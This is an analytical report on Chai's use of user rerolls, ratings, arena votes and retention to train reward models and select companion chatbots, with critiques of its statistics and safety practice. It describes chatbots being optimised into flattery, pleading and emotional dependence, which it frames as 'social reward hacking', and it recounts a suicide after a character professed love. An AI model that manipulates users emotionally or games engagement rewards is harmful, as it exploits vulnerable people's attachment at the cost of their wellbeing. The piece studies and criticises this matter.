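For the main comparison, Chai divided new users into four groups and followed them for thirty days. One group had no reward model. The other three had reward models of the same size, trained on the continuation label, the no-reroll label, or both. The figures below are changes relative to the group without a reward model.

| Label | Mean conversation length | Reroll rate | Retention at day 30 |
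|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% (± 4.4) |
| User does not reroll | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% (± 4.5) |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% (± 4.5) |

These are proportional gains. If 10 in every 100 new users would have remained without a reward model, a 30.3% improvement means about 13 remained. Chai did not publish the actual share of users who remained.

The reward model trained on the continuation label lengthened conversations the most, by more than six times as much as the no-reroll model did, so Chai would have chosen that label based on its quick test. But the continuation model improved retention the least. The no-reroll model kept about twice as many extra users to the end of the month.

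How much of this could be chance depends on the error figures. The authors do not define them, but they look like standard errors, the typical distance between a measured value and the true one. All three gains in retention are then too large to be likely accidents, since even the smallest is 2.7 times its error. For the gap between two labels, the errors combine as

$$\sqrt{4.5^2 + 4.4^2} \approx 6.3$$

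The combined label beat the continuation label by 18.2 points, or 2.9 times that error, so this result is firm. The no-reroll label beat the continuation label by 12.6 points, or twice the error. A gap that size would appear by chance about one time in 20 if the labels were equal, so the result is fairly good evidence but worth repeating. The combined label beat the no-reroll label by 5.6 points, which is less than the error, so the experiment doesn't establish that adding continuation helped retention. The calculation slightly overstates the error because the three groups share a baseline and therefore have some error in common. Correcting for that would strengthen the evidence for the 12.6-point gap but leave the 5.6-point gap in doubt.

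One plausible explanation for the reversal is that users reroll for different faults than those that make them end a chat. If a captain character finishes every reply with a question or a threat, users will keep answering, and a reward model trained on continuation labels will learn to prefer such replies. Users are more likely to reroll when the captain forgets his own ship's name. Removing such mistakes may not lengthen the current chat, but the user may think better of the app and return the next week. If so, the no-reroll label mostly rewarded immersion. But replies that make a user feel wanted could also avoid rerolls and bring the user back, and the retention figures can't distinguish between the two explanations.

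The reroll rates make the first account harder to accept. If the no-reroll model had helped by removing replies that people disliked, its users should have rerolled less than anyone else. But rerolls fell by about 8% or 9% in all three groups, and the continuation model had the largest fall. The table has no error estimates, so these differences may be noise. The no-reroll model may also have kept more fussy users in the app, whose later rerolls hid part of its success. Chai found a label that improved retention but did not find out why it worked.

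Keeping more people could also have held down the no-reroll model's average conversation length, because the average would include brief visits from half-hearted users who would otherwise have left within the month. The reward model could therefore have lengthened individual users' chats despite the 3.6% figure.

The paper's abstract does not mention the reversal. It says the approach raised conversation length by up to 70%, which "translates to" a rise of more than 30% in retention, but the reward model that improved retention by 30.3% lengthened conversations by 16.8%. The tables and main text contain no gain in length above 54%. The 70% figure may come from multiplying Chai's best result with four candidates by the separate gain from using 16, which gives about 71%. The experiment's main finding was that a label can be good for increasing either length or retention and much less good for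 increasing the other, but a reader of the abstract alone would conclude that longer chats bring people back.

The paper also seems to misinterpret how its retention gains grew over time. Each reward model's advantage grew in proportion to the logarithm of the number of days, so it rose about as much between day 1 and day 5 as between day 5 and day 30. The paper's explanation is that users left at a constant rate, which the reward model reduced. With constant rates, however, the advantage would grow at least in proportion to the number of days. Logarithmic growth better fits a population that loses many users early and then shrinks more and more slowly. This doesn't affect the percentages at day 30, but the paper's explanation would be an unreliable basis for predicting retention after that.

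### Why four stars told Chai so little

Of every 1,000 ratings users gave to replies, 843 were four stars (the maximum), 108 were three, 31 were two and 16 were one. Irvine and colleagues trained three reward models on these ratings, each with a different minimum rating for a good reply, and tested them against the plain chatbot. A minimum of two stars raised conversation length by 8.7%, three stars by 9.8%, and four stars by 1.2%. Each estimate had an error of about 2.5 percentage points, so the four-star model may have had no effect, and the small difference between the other two could easily be due to chance.

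When most people give the top score, it covers everything from merely acceptable replies to the best one the user has ever read. A reward model trained to predict four stars cannot distinguish between them. Low ratings are more informative because they are rare. A standard measure of an event's information is the negative base-two logarithm of its probability. By this measure, a four-star rating carries a quarter of a bit and a one-star rating carries about six bits, or 24 times as much.

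If a reply needs at least two stars to count as good, 16 of every 1,000 ratings are bad, all of them one-star. With a minimum of three stars, 47 are bad, all from users who were plainly unhappy. With a minimum of four, 155 are bad, but 108 of those are three-star ratings, which are decent marks on a four-star scale. The reward model then has to learn what separates a decent reply from a slightly better one, using ratings from people who may not agree on the difference between three stars and four. Irvine and colleagues concluded that avoiding one-star and two-star replies mattered more than seeking out four-star ones.

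A model trained to avoid low ratings mainly learns to leave out nonsense, broken sentences and replies that ignore the user, which any reader would want. A model would be more likely to learn emotional pull, such as flattery or longing, from training for the highest ratings, but Chai's ratings were too crowded at the top of the scale to teach it much. A scale with more room at the top might have given a different result.

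Ratings did worse than continuation in these tests, but the comparison may be unfair. The paper doesn't give the number of ratings used for training. If 1% of the dataset's 50 million rows had ratings, there were about half a million. Chai's no-reroll models needed between 1.5 million and three million rows to lengthen conversations by about 9%, so each rating may have improved the reward model more than each row of reroll data did. This is only a possibility, because the tests took place at different times and the half-million figure is an estimate.

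There is no reported test of whether the models trained on star ratings improved retention. Chai normally gave a reward model a month-long trial only if it set a new record for conversation length, and these models did not come close. The no-reroll model would also have failed that requirement, and Chai discovered its effect on retention only because it ran the trial anyway.

### More data, more candidates and more waiting

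The paper's clearest trend concerns the amount of training data. Irvine and colleagues trained versions of the small reward model on between 62,000 and 24 million rows, using the continuation label, and fitted a line to the results:

$$\text{gain in length (\%)} = 11.4 \log_{10}(n) - 50.3$$

Here $n$ is the number of rows. The line predicts a gain of about 4% at 62,000 rows and 34% at 24 million, with no gain below about 26,000. Each doubling of the data adds 3.4 percentage points. The best model lengthened conversations by about 50%. Most of the difference from the line's prediction comes from a jump of 14 points at eight million rows, which the authors attribute to giving the reward model more of the conversation to read. A caption suggests that they changed the label at the same time, so the 50% isn't purely a result of more data.

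Making the reward model ten times larger added 5.0 points, compared with 11.4 for ten times as much data. The largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, did no better than one half its size. A company with many users and modest computing power could therefore do well at this kind of training, which gives it a reason to record every reroll. Chai planned to build a "data fly-wheel", in which new conversations would retrain the reward model and the chatbot in turn. Wang used the same metaphor for Character.AI that month.

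Results for rerolls followed a similar pattern. No-reroll models trained on 1.5, 3, 6 and 12 million rows raised conversation length by 8.6%, 9.0%, 16.0% and 20.6%. The continuation label raised it by 50.9% with 12 million rows. Over thirty days, the no-reroll label raised it by only 3.6% and the continuation label by 23.6%. The short tests lasted hours and included existing users as well as new ones. According to the paper, results from different periods are not directly comparable because the app's audience kept changing. The continuation label did better in both tests, but the 50.9% figure is misleading unless the test is named.

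Generating more candidate replies also lengthened conversations. Going from four to eight added 6.9%, and going from four to 16 added 13.6%, so each doubling added about the same amount. Each doubling also doubled the cost of generating replies and made users wait longer. To measure the effect of waiting, Chai deliberately delayed its replies. A one-second delay shortened conversations by 3.0%, and a two-second delay shortened them by 6.1%, nearly as much as going from four candidates to eight had lengthened them. Chai kept to four, and its blog post says 32 would have been too slow even to test.

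The delay experiment also shows that conversation length reveals little about the quality of the writing. When replies arrived two seconds late, conversation length fell by 6%, although the writing was no worse. Conversation length changes with anything that makes it easier or harder to continue, so a rise could come from better stories, more emotional pull or a faster server. A/B testing rules out server speed if both groups wait equally long, but it doesn't separate the other two explanations.

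Chai also tested its reward model with a second chatbot, Pygmalion, which is another version of GPT-J with different fine-tuning. Compared with Chai's own chatbot without the reward model, conversations were 16.4% longer with Pygmalion alone, 36.9% longer with Chai's chatbot and the reward model, and 54.3% longer with Pygmalion and the reward model. The last figure is close to the sum of the other two, so the reward model had evidently learned more than the habitual mistakes of one chatbot. Since both chatbots were built on GPT-J, the result doesn't show whether the reward model would work with a very different one.

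### An unfinished paper and unread replies

Irvine and colleagues posted the paper on 10 March 2023 and revised it on 30 March, but never finished it. It gives the benefit of marking the last two replies as bad, instead of only the last one, as "X%". It also has an X in place of the error on the 16-candidate result and the size of the dataset in later tests. One table appears twice, and the sentence that should introduce the reroll results breaks off halfway. The comparison of GPT-2 with RoBERTa, another language model, still contains a note to add a line explaining why RoBERTa did noticeably worse as a reward model.

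The numbers may still be right, and most come with error estimates and a description of the test. But every author had a connection to the work, the company was reporting on its own product, and the paper gives no sign that anyone outside the company checked the results. The missing values also make some claims impossible to assess. It would be reasonable to rely on the large differences, such as the effect of the no-reroll label on retention, and to treat the small ones as provisional.

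The paper does not measure whether users were better off. Chai did not ask them whether they were glad they had spent the time, felt less lonely or had tried to stop. Vice's *He Would Still Be Here* (2023) reported the death by suicide of a Belgian man who had talked to a Chai character for six weeks. His widow shared messages in which the character said it loved him and was jealous of her. Thomas Rialan, a co-founder of Chai and co-author of the paper, told Vice that the makers of GPT-J were not to blame, because "all the optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging" was Chai's own work.

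His remark is good evidence that Chai wanted its chatbot to be emotional. It is weaker evidence about reward models, because it could equally refer to the training on novels, and Vice did not establish whether a reward model selected any of the messages the man received. But the case does show that Chai's measures are incomplete, since a man who came back for six weeks and wrote at length would have improved the figures for both retention and conversation length.

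The paper also doesn't report what kind of reply the reward models preferred. The system scored four candidate replies to each message, so a few people could fairly easily have read several hundred sets and counted how often the winner was more coherent, more flirtatious or just longer than the others. Beauchamp knew that a measure of users' approval could reward something superficial. He told Latent Space that he could make any language model 20% funnier, as users judged it, by training it to swear. Making characters say "don't leave me" more often could be a similar shortcut, and either would be easy to miss in a table of averages.

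Outsiders could do some of this work themselves, because in March 2023 the company uploaded a GPT-2 reward model, ChaiML's *reward_models_100_170000000_cp_498032* (2023), to the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The 170000000 in its name matches the 170 million rows of reroll, edit, rating and end-of-conversation data that the blog post describes. A researcher could write two versions of the captain's reply and see which the model scores higher. In one he would stay in character and search for the map, and in the other he would beg the stowaway not to leave him. A few hundred such pairs, matched for length and grammar, would show whether this reward model favoured replies that plead with the user over replies that continue the story.

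## Chai's use of user choices to tune and select models, 2023 to 2026

In its 2023 experiments, Chai used rerolls and ratings to choose among four replies from one chatbot. It soon began using its customers' judgements to choose among whole chatbots too, including many built by outside developers. These developers submit their models through Chaiverse, a platform Chai opened in April 2023. A developer takes an open model, usually one of Meta's Llama models, trains it further on any data they like, and submits it with a short command. Chai then hosts the model and lets some of its users talk to it. According to Chai Research's white paper *Chaiverse* (2024), developers had submitted 1,211 models by January 2024.

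### What users see and how they vote

Chai Research's engineering post *Chai Prize* describes an early version of the platform. When a user switched on a beta mode and agreed to share the conversation, the system picked a submitted model, usually a recent one, for them to chat with. When the user left the chat, or after a certain number of messages, the app asked for a thumbs-up rating and a written comment. Developers could read the comments alongside the anonymised chats, and Chai aimed to get them the first feedback within about five minutes.

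By early 2025 Chai was asking users to compare replies directly. Beauchamp told Latent Space that users see replies from two models and say which is better. *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) had set up a public contest of this kind, with anonymous models paired at random, and Beauchamp said he liked its simplicity. On *Chaiverse*, the download page for its developer software, Chai Research calls its version "arena mode" and promises the top developers on its leaderboard a share of a million-dollar prize. Developers can also submit reward models and mixtures of chatbots.

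A vote of this kind is better evidence of preference than a swipe because the user can compare both replies and knows that they are judging. But only users who chose to enter arena mode vote, and they have to step out of the story briefly to do so. Beauchamp didn't explain whether the winning reply is then kept.

The change also narrowed what people were judging. A thumbs-up at the end of a chat can reflect whether a character, such as a ship's captain, still remembered a missing map forty messages later. A vote between two replies covers only the captain's next message, so it is less likely to penalize a model that writes striking single replies but loses track of the story over an hour.

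### From votes to a rating

Chai turns the votes into an Elo rating, a system that chess players use. Each model has a number, and the difference between two models' numbers predicts how often one will beat the other. On the usual scale,

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the ratings. If users prefer A in 60% of votes, the formula gives

$$R_A - R_B = 400 \log_{10}\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 70$$

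A model with a 70-point Elo lead wins about three votes out of five, whether the two models are rated 1,070 and 1,000 or 1,270 and 1,200. Elo uses the Bradley-Terry formula in different units, with one point of reward-model score equal to about 174 Elo points. Here the rating applies to a whole chatbot rather than a single reply.

One rating covers every kind of conversation. Suppose model A wins 90% of votes against model B in romances and 30% in detective stories. If half the votes come from each genre, A wins 60% overall and leads by 70 points, although B would suit detective fans much better. If three-quarters of the votes come from romances, A wins 75% and its lead grows to about 190 points, even though neither model has changed.

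One of the podcast's hosts raised this problem, pointing out that some people come to Chai for role-play, some for something like therapy and some for sex. Beauchamp answered that tastes are more alike than one would expect. He said one person may give a joke ten out of ten and another seven, but one rarely loves what the other finds dull, so a single ranking works well for nearly everyone. He also thought AI characters were not yet varied enough for personal recommendations to help much. Chai could use its votes to check whether tastes are that similar, by computing separate ratings for each kind of chat, but Beauchamp gave no figures.

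### From thirty days to three hours

Beauchamp said a model needs about 5,000 completions (replies) for an accurate ranking. Elsewhere in the interview he said 5,000 users. That would be a stronger test, since a few hundred keen users could produce 5,000 votes. If the votes are independent and the opponents' ratings are well established, the rating of a model near the middle of the table has a standard error of about five Elo points. That is precise enough to distinguish a model that wins 52% of the time from one that wins half.

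The rating is less precise when a company tests a hundred models a week, as Chai was doing by then, and keeps the best. If all hundred were equally good, luck alone would put the top model's measured rating about 12 points above its true rating. Testing the winner again on new votes corrects this and takes little time at this speed.

Beauchamp said Chai had cut the feedback loop of its retention tests from 30 days to about three hours, and that a team which once tested three models a week, or five in a month, could now test 20 to 50 a day. Thirty-day retention can't be measured in three hours, so the faster tests use an Elo score based on votes, and the value of that score depends on how well it predicts retention. In Chai's own 2023 comparison of labels, the reward model with the biggest gain in conversation length had the smallest gain in retention. Beauchamp did not say how closely votes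 and retention agree.

Fast scores also change what developers do. Beauchamp described newcomers whose first model rates poorly and who then try one idea after another without improvement until something suddenly works. They keep that change and build on it. A developer doesn't need to know why a change won votes, or intend its effect on users. If characters that plead with the user happened to win, this process could select for pleading and spread it through the leaderboard, even if no developer ever trained on a preference pair.

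### Several models in one conversation

After ranking the models, Chai needed a way to use more than one of the good ones. In *Blending Is All You Need*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested a system that picks one of three models at random to write each reply. The chosen model continues from the whole conversation, including the other two models' replies. The captain might be witty in one reply and careful about the plot in the next. Because each model tends to continue in the style of the text just before it, some of the wit may carry over into the careful reply. Only one model runs per message, so the mixture takes about as much computing power as a single small model.

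The three models were Pygmalion and a Chai model, with six billion parameters each, and Vicuna, with 13 billion. Lu and colleagues compared the blend with each of them alone and with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which they said had 175 billion parameters. Each new user talked to only one of these systems. The researchers measured retention and engagement, which they defined using the share of a group's users who were active at a given time.

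They report that the blend beat all three of its components and GPT-3.5 on both measures at day 20. To summarise the whole period, they fitted a line to each system's engagement relative to Pygmalion's:

$$\log(\text{engagement ratio on day } t) = \Delta\alpha + \Delta\gamma \log t$$

Here $\Delta\alpha$ is the initial advantage and $\Delta\gamma$ is how fast it grows. The blend scored 1.7 on $\Delta\alpha$ and 2.1 on $\Delta\gamma$, GPT-3.5 scored 0.5 and 1.4, and no component exceeded 0.3 on either. GPT-3.5 needed about 20 times as much computation per reply as the blend.

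The order of the systems is more reliable than the numbers. If the values 1.7 and 2.1 are put into the printed formula, the blend's users would be about 3,000 times as engaged as Pygmalion's on day 20, so the table must use a scale that the paper doesn't explain. Vicuna lost users more slowly than the blend but kept far fewer at the start. Lu and colleagues estimate that it would need about a year to catch up, but their rounded figures give a month or less. They also put the group size at 5,000 in one place and at least 10,000 in another, and label the same results as both day 20 and day 30.

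The comparison with GPT-3.5 is also weak because each small model had extra training on conversations and a reward model from Chai's 2023 work to choose its replies, and Lu and colleagues mention neither for GPT-3.5. The blend may therefore have beaten GPT-3.5 as much because of several years of Chai's user data as because of blending. The comparison with the three component models is fairer because they all had both advantages. It supports the narrower claim that Chai's users stayed more engaged with the blend than with any one of its components.

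Choosing a model at random ignores what Chai knows about which model suits which conversation. As a next step, Lu and colleagues proposed a classifier that would pick the model for each reply. They suggested training it on rerolls, which had earlier counted against individual replies, because a reroll is also a sign that the wrong model was chosen.

The January white paper sketches such a "controller". It gives every model and every conversation a short list of numbers for qualities such as role-play, creativity and information. To score a model for a conversation, it multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results, and it would pick the model with the highest score. A model with 0.1, 0.8 and 0.3 scores 0.49 in a conversation with 0.4, 0.3 and 0.7. Chai Research's *Introducing*, a post announcing a 65-billion-parameter crowdsourced model as the app's default, credits a controller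 with raising engagement by more than 20%. About a year later Beauchamp, who preferred the random draw, told Latent Space that predicting the best model for each request had turned out to be expensive and "not a huge source of" improvement.

### Training on the choices

Chai also continued to train its models with user data while it was selecting among them. The list below comes from Chai Research's own timeline, on its recruiting page, and no outside auditor has confirmed the claims. The timeline gives no group sizes, error estimates or definition of engagement.

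| Date | Change | Gain that Chai claims |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Best-of-eight selection | No figure |
| March 2024 | DPO on user preference data | 20% more engagement |
| August 2024 | DPO in every production blend | No figure |
| September 2024 | Reward model with 13 billion parameters | No figure |
| March 2025 | GRPO | 15% more engagement |
| December 2025 | Two models with 235 billion parameters | 25% more screen time and revenue |

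Best-of-eight extended the 2023 system, which chose from four replies. As ranked by the reward model, the average chosen reply would rise from the 80th percentile to the 89th with eight candidates, and to the 94th with 16. Cost and delay had kept Chai to four in 2023, but it was generating 16 by the time of the podcast.

DPO trains the chatbot directly on preference pairs. It can go further than selection because it makes the chatbot produce the preferred kind of reply more often. Chai claims that the gain from DPO "stacked well" with its reward model, which is plausible because the reward model would then be choosing the best of eight from a better set. Users' preferences then affected each message twice, through the chatbot's training and through the choice of reply. If both sets of data contained the same bias, such as one towards flattery, the two steps together would strengthen it.

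The timeline doesn't specify where the preference pairs came from. Arena votes would give pairs in the right form, and swipes would give many more. The only detail it adds for August 2024 is that the team had "iterated on optimization targets and data selection", which is too vague to show what changed.

The 13-billion-parameter reward model was about a hundred times the size of the one used in most of the 2023 tests. In 2023, a reward model with 1.5 billion parameters had done no better than a model half its size. Chai may have found that larger reward models perform better when given more data or longer conversations, but it has not reported the result that led it to use one.

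Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning. The chatbot writes several replies to one message, a scoring system scores each one, and training makes those above the group's average more likely. Training can continue with new replies and scores long after the recorded votes are used up, so the chatbot's character depends even more on what the scoring system rewards.

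Chai's users vote on which reply they prefer, but the company decides what the votes are used for, and it has been fairly open about its goals. According to its timeline, the PPO model of May 2023 was trained to lower the probability that a chat session ends. The January 2024 white paper calls engagement, measured by screen time, the company's "north-star metric", and treats rerolls, star ratings and conversation length as quicker stand-ins for it. In November 2025, Chai said its new research aimed to increase "user revenue and screentime".

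### Beauchamp's case for letting users decide

Beauchamp's argument for letting users decide begins with a complaint he made in the podcast, that "middle-aged men in Silicon Valley" train most AI and settle what is funny, cool or boring for everyone else. He compared this to the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and Chaiverse to Wikipedia, where anybody can contribute. When Chai let people write their own characters, they made kinds he would never have thought of, including a playground bully for people who enjoy an argument.

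He also thinks votes are a better measure than tests designed by experts. In his view, every benchmark measures what the developer cares about only indirectly, and models eventually reach the top score, so someone has to invent another. Asking which reply is better remains useful however much models improve. He called Elo "a fantastic north star" for this reason, the same term the white paper had used for screen time. He doesn't believe a company can fool people who use its product for 90 minutes at a sitting, because anyone bored with Chai can open Character.AI the next day.

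This is a good argument against letting a few employees decide what counts as entertaining, but a weaker one that votes measure what is good for the voter. Easy switching protects bored users, but users attached to a character can't take it to a rival app. Users choosing between two replies also can't vote to spend less time on the app. And Beauchamp knew that votes could reward something shallow, because he had found that swearing wins them.

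He described swiping through TikTok videos for 40 minutes, enjoying each one, and then feeling that he had wasted his time. So by his own account, people can keep choosing something and later regret the total time they spent on it. He believes chatting with characters is different because people take part instead of just watching, and so feel no remorse. As evidence he cited users who say the app has helped them with depression or eating disorders. Those accounts may well be true, but people who regretted their time are less likely to write to the company about it. Screen time and Elo don't measure whether users are glad of a long session, but Chai could ask a random sample of them a day later.

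### Safety and the selection score

In the post about its 65-billion-parameter model, Chai wrote that guardrails "can ruin an experience and frustrate users" and claimed to have cut the "false-negative rate" by 80% while keeping safety constant. A false negative in a safety filter is normally a harmful message that gets through, but the context suggests that Chai meant harmless messages that the filter had blocked. Chai listed intelligence, creativity and alignment as its criteria for choosing models, and defined alignment as respect for the user's intent.

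Beauchamp said in the podcast that Chai had used one safety test to get past a particular problem, and that within a month the models did so well on it that the team no longer needed it. Such a test can't affect how models are ranked once they all pass it.

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, published a more detailed account after requiring four companion apps to answer questions about July to September 2025. According to its *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, Chai did not check the outputs of all the relevant models behind its service, and did not direct users to help when it detected self-harm in their messages. It had the equivalent of 6.5 staff responsible for safety, including engineers who spent at most 40% of their time on it. Chai told the regulator that its staff "red-teamed" each model before release by trying to provoke bad behaviour. It also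 reported two measurements: how often users were in conversations on prohibited topics, and a "family friendly score" based on how many pornographic replies a model produced in use.

The family friendly score is the closest thing to a safety term in Chai's selection of models, since it gives each chatbot a number from real conversations, as Elo does. The two scores may well conflict. Beauchamp told Latent Space that people would be "shocked" by the correlation between votes and content that is not family friendly. Chai could combine the scores by subtracting a penalty from Elo, so that a slightly less popular but cleaner model can win, or by rejecting models below a minimum family friendly score and ranking the rest by votes alone. Chai told eSafety that it used the score to reduce pornographic replies, but eSafety does not report which of these methods it used, if either. The white paper's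 formula for training its controller adds up errors in predicting rerolls, ratings and conversation length, and has no term for safety.

In 2026 the company began to say much more about safety. Chai Research's *CHAI 3X Annual Growth Reaching $70M ARR & Latest AI Safety Update* (2026), a February press release, describes a moderation system that filters out harmful content and a classifier that scans chats for signs of suicidal thinking. A month later, Chai Research's *Chai AI Research, 5,000+ GPU Cluster and Regulatory Compliance* (2026) called safety "a performance metric, not a filter" and said that material on suicide prevention went directly into training. If that is literally true, safety now affects which models Chai builds. But the release gives no metric, weight or result, and the company's help page, Chai Research's *Safety Center*, describes a system closer to a filter, which scans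 every user message for self-harm content, refuses or replaces the reply, and refers people who express an intention to harm themselves to crisis services. That would fix one of the failings eSafety found.

Apart from checks that users are adults, the safety measures Chai has described mostly concern prohibited content, such as self-harm material, pornography and the sexualisation of children. A captain character who tells a lonely user every night that he can't bear to be left alone would break none of those rules. He would pass the family friendly score and, if users liked him, also do well on votes and screen time. In July 2026, with the app under review by Apple, Beauchamp told PRUnderground (2026), a press-release service, that Chai wanted to "delight our customers" and protect their long-term wellbeing. He described a new governance system and more human oversight, but no measurement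 of wellbeing that could count against a popular model.

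## Why the kept reply may be the more emotionally gripping one

If users kept a captain's pleading replies slightly more often than his calmer ones, training on their choices could make pleading much more common.

Users swipe in the middle of a scene. Suppose the user is playing a stowaway who has just confessed to stealing the map. In one reply, the captain locks her in the hold and sets a new course. In the other, he locks her up but comes back at midnight because he can't stop thinking about her. The user keeps whichever reply they would rather answer, so the record shows what they wanted to happen next, but not how they wanted to spend the evening or whether they want more scenes like it in general. A reply in which the character flatters, desires or needs the user has an advantage because it is about them and asks for a response. If enough users choose such replies, a reward model will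 learn to favor them, and training will make them more common.

People do choose between replies mid-scene, and training on those choices does make the winning kinds of reply more common. It is uncertain whether emotional replies win more often, but even a small advantage would be enough for training to make them more common.

### How a small preference becomes a large share

Suppose, as an invented example, that users choosing between an emotionally intense reply and a restrained one keep the intense one 60% of the time. A reward model trained on these choices with the Bradley-Terry formula will score intense replies higher by the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4, or about 0.405.

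Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what training does with such a gap. Their subject is chatbots that agree with users' false beliefs, but the mathematics applies to any trait. If training works perfectly, the new probability of a reply $y$ in conversation $x$ is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the chatbot before training, $r$ is the reward, and $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the DPO formula rearranged, with the same $\beta$. (Shapira and colleagues use the letter for the inverse of this constant, so their 5 is 0.2 here.)

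With $\beta$ at 0.2, training multiplies the odds of an intense reply by

$$e^{0.405/0.2} = 1.5^5 \approx 7.6$$

The odds of an intense reply rise from 30 to 70, or 0.43, to 3.25. About 76% of the replies users get are now intense, though they preferred the intense reply only 60% of the time.

A high $\beta$ keeps the chatbot much as it was, while a low one lets it chase small differences in reward.

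| β | Odds multiplied by | Share of intense replies after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 39% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 49% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 76% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 96% |

A developer would probably choose $\beta$ by checking whether the replies stay coherent and popular, without considering emotion. Repeating the training has the same effect as lowering $\beta$. Two rounds at 0.2, with the second starting from the result of the first, also end at 96% if users' tastes stay the same.

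The example assumes that the reward model learns the 60% preference exactly, that training reaches the formula's ideal result, and that the preference is the same in every scene. It also gives all intense replies one score and all restrained replies another. This last simplification matters a lot because, as Shapira and colleagues show, the average gap in reward determines the direction of change only when training is gentle. When training is strong, the highest-scoring replies count for much more.

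Suppose one restrained reply in ten is superb and scores 1.0, while the other restrained replies score 0 and the intense ones still score 0.405. Intense replies now win 58% of comparisons with restrained ones. With $\beta$ at 1, their share of the model's replies rises from 30% to 35%. With stronger training, at a $\beta$ of 0.2, it falls to 17% because the superb restrained replies become the norm. So a win rate above half doesn't guarantee that strong training will favour emotion. But the fall depends on the reward model recognising the superb replies, and a small one that reads 200 words of the story may not.

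The result also depends on the starting share of pleading replies. If a chatbot never pleads, this formula has no pleading to multiply. Chai's 2023 chatbot had apparently learned from light novels and erotica, so plenty of its replies would already have expressed longing.

Best-of-N selection has no $\beta$, but the number of candidates has a similar effect. If the reward model scored every intense reply above every restrained one, best-of-four would show a restrained reply only when all four candidates were restrained. That would happen 24% of the time, so the intense share would, by coincidence, again be 76%. If other qualities also affected the scores, so that an intense reply outscored a restrained one only 60% of the time, the share would be about 37%.

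### What users want next and what they want on reflection

Economists use "revealed preference" to mean what people want, as inferred from what they choose. This inference assumes, for instance, that a person's choices are consistent. Kirk and colleagues avoided the term for the ratings in their PRISM dataset and wrote "contextual preference" instead, meaning what a person favoured in that conversation. A considered preference is what the person would endorse after thinking it over. Shazeer and Beauchamp both defended letting users decide, and their case is strongest when users' contextual and considered preferences match.

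Hannah Rose Kirk, who led the PRISM work, has also argued that chatbots can earn short-term rewards at the expense of a person's long-term psychological wellbeing. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) calls this "social reward hacking". In AI research, reward hacking means earning a reward in a way that defeats the designers' purpose, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases to have more mess to clear up. In the social version, an AI system earns its reward by using social cues to shape what a person wants and perceives. The paper's examples of short-term rewards are longer conversations, more disclosure of personal information and positive ratings of replies. Having a reply kept would be a similar reward.

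Nobody has to intend this. Kirk and colleagues think it may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it, because people can at least recognise and guard against a deliberate manipulator. They also argue that the user's tastes, which the system is trained to satisfy, change during the relationship. A user may open the captain's story for the sea battles and, after thirty messages of lingering looks, want the midnight visit. Their swipe then accurately records a taste that the chatbot helped to create.

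This part of the argument applies less well to swipes than to other signals. Both replies in a preference pair follow the same conversation, so the pair gives no credit to the thirty earlier messages that built the user's taste. Those messages are reinforced only if they won comparisons of their own. A reward for retention, however, can credit anything that brings the user back the next day, including an attachment that took weeks to form. The two signals could even conflict. Suppose the captain says he will be miserable all night if the stowaway leaves. Many users might find that unpleasant and swipe it away. If the guilt still brought some of them back in the morning, a reward for retention would favour the line they had rejected.

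*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* is a conceptual paper, but Kirk later ran a large experiment, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers altered the internal activity of an open Llama model to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". The most relationship-seeking version joked, expressed feelings, claimed to have had experiences and showed a personal interest in the user, while the least relationship-seeking version was formal and distant. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions, and the participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

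After each conversation, participants rated the model from 0 to 100. In the first session, they found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to four points, as people tired of the warm versions and came to like the cold ones. They never rated the warm versions as more helpful. Yet people with warm versions reported an average of six points more sadness when conversations ended, and a stronger wish for AI companionship in future. Four weeks with a warm version made no detectable difference to their emotional or social health.

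Across the whole trial, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more would show this pattern. Swipes record immediate preferences, and the researchers conclude that short-term preferences, which developers usually train on, overstate how much people will later approve of relationship-seeking behaviour.

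The trial also found that moderately warm versions were the most appealing and that the warmest put people off. If the same holds for characters, users would start to swipe past the captain once he became too needy, and the 60% win rate in the example would fall as training went on. But the moderately warm versions also produced the most attachment, so users' tastes might stop the captain's drift at about the point where people get most attached to him.

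The participants talked to a general chatbot about their feelings or about politics, and they rated whole conversations. Someone who knows they are writing a pirate story may react differently to a declaration of love. Adorno, Moharir and Kandala reach a similar conclusion by simulation in *Loneliness as a Case Study for Social Reward Misalignment*. When trained on engagement, their simulated agents learned to give immediate relief from loneliness without improving the underlying condition. But the simulation has a built-in rule that repeated short-term comfort causes cumulative harm, so it illustrates the worry more than it tests it.

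Users sometimes report the conflict themselves. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,078 Reddit posts about Character.AI, including 830 about "addiction". Several people shared screenshots showing more than 19 hours of use in a day. One who averaged nearly seven hours a day had expected the app to cure their loneliness but found that it made them lonelier. These people presumably kept thousands of replies. Others were grateful, including one who thought the app had drawn them away from more harmful addictions. Because the researchers searched for posts about addiction, the counts don't measure how common the problem is, but the posts do show that some people regret a pattern of use made up of their own choices.

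### The reasons people swipe

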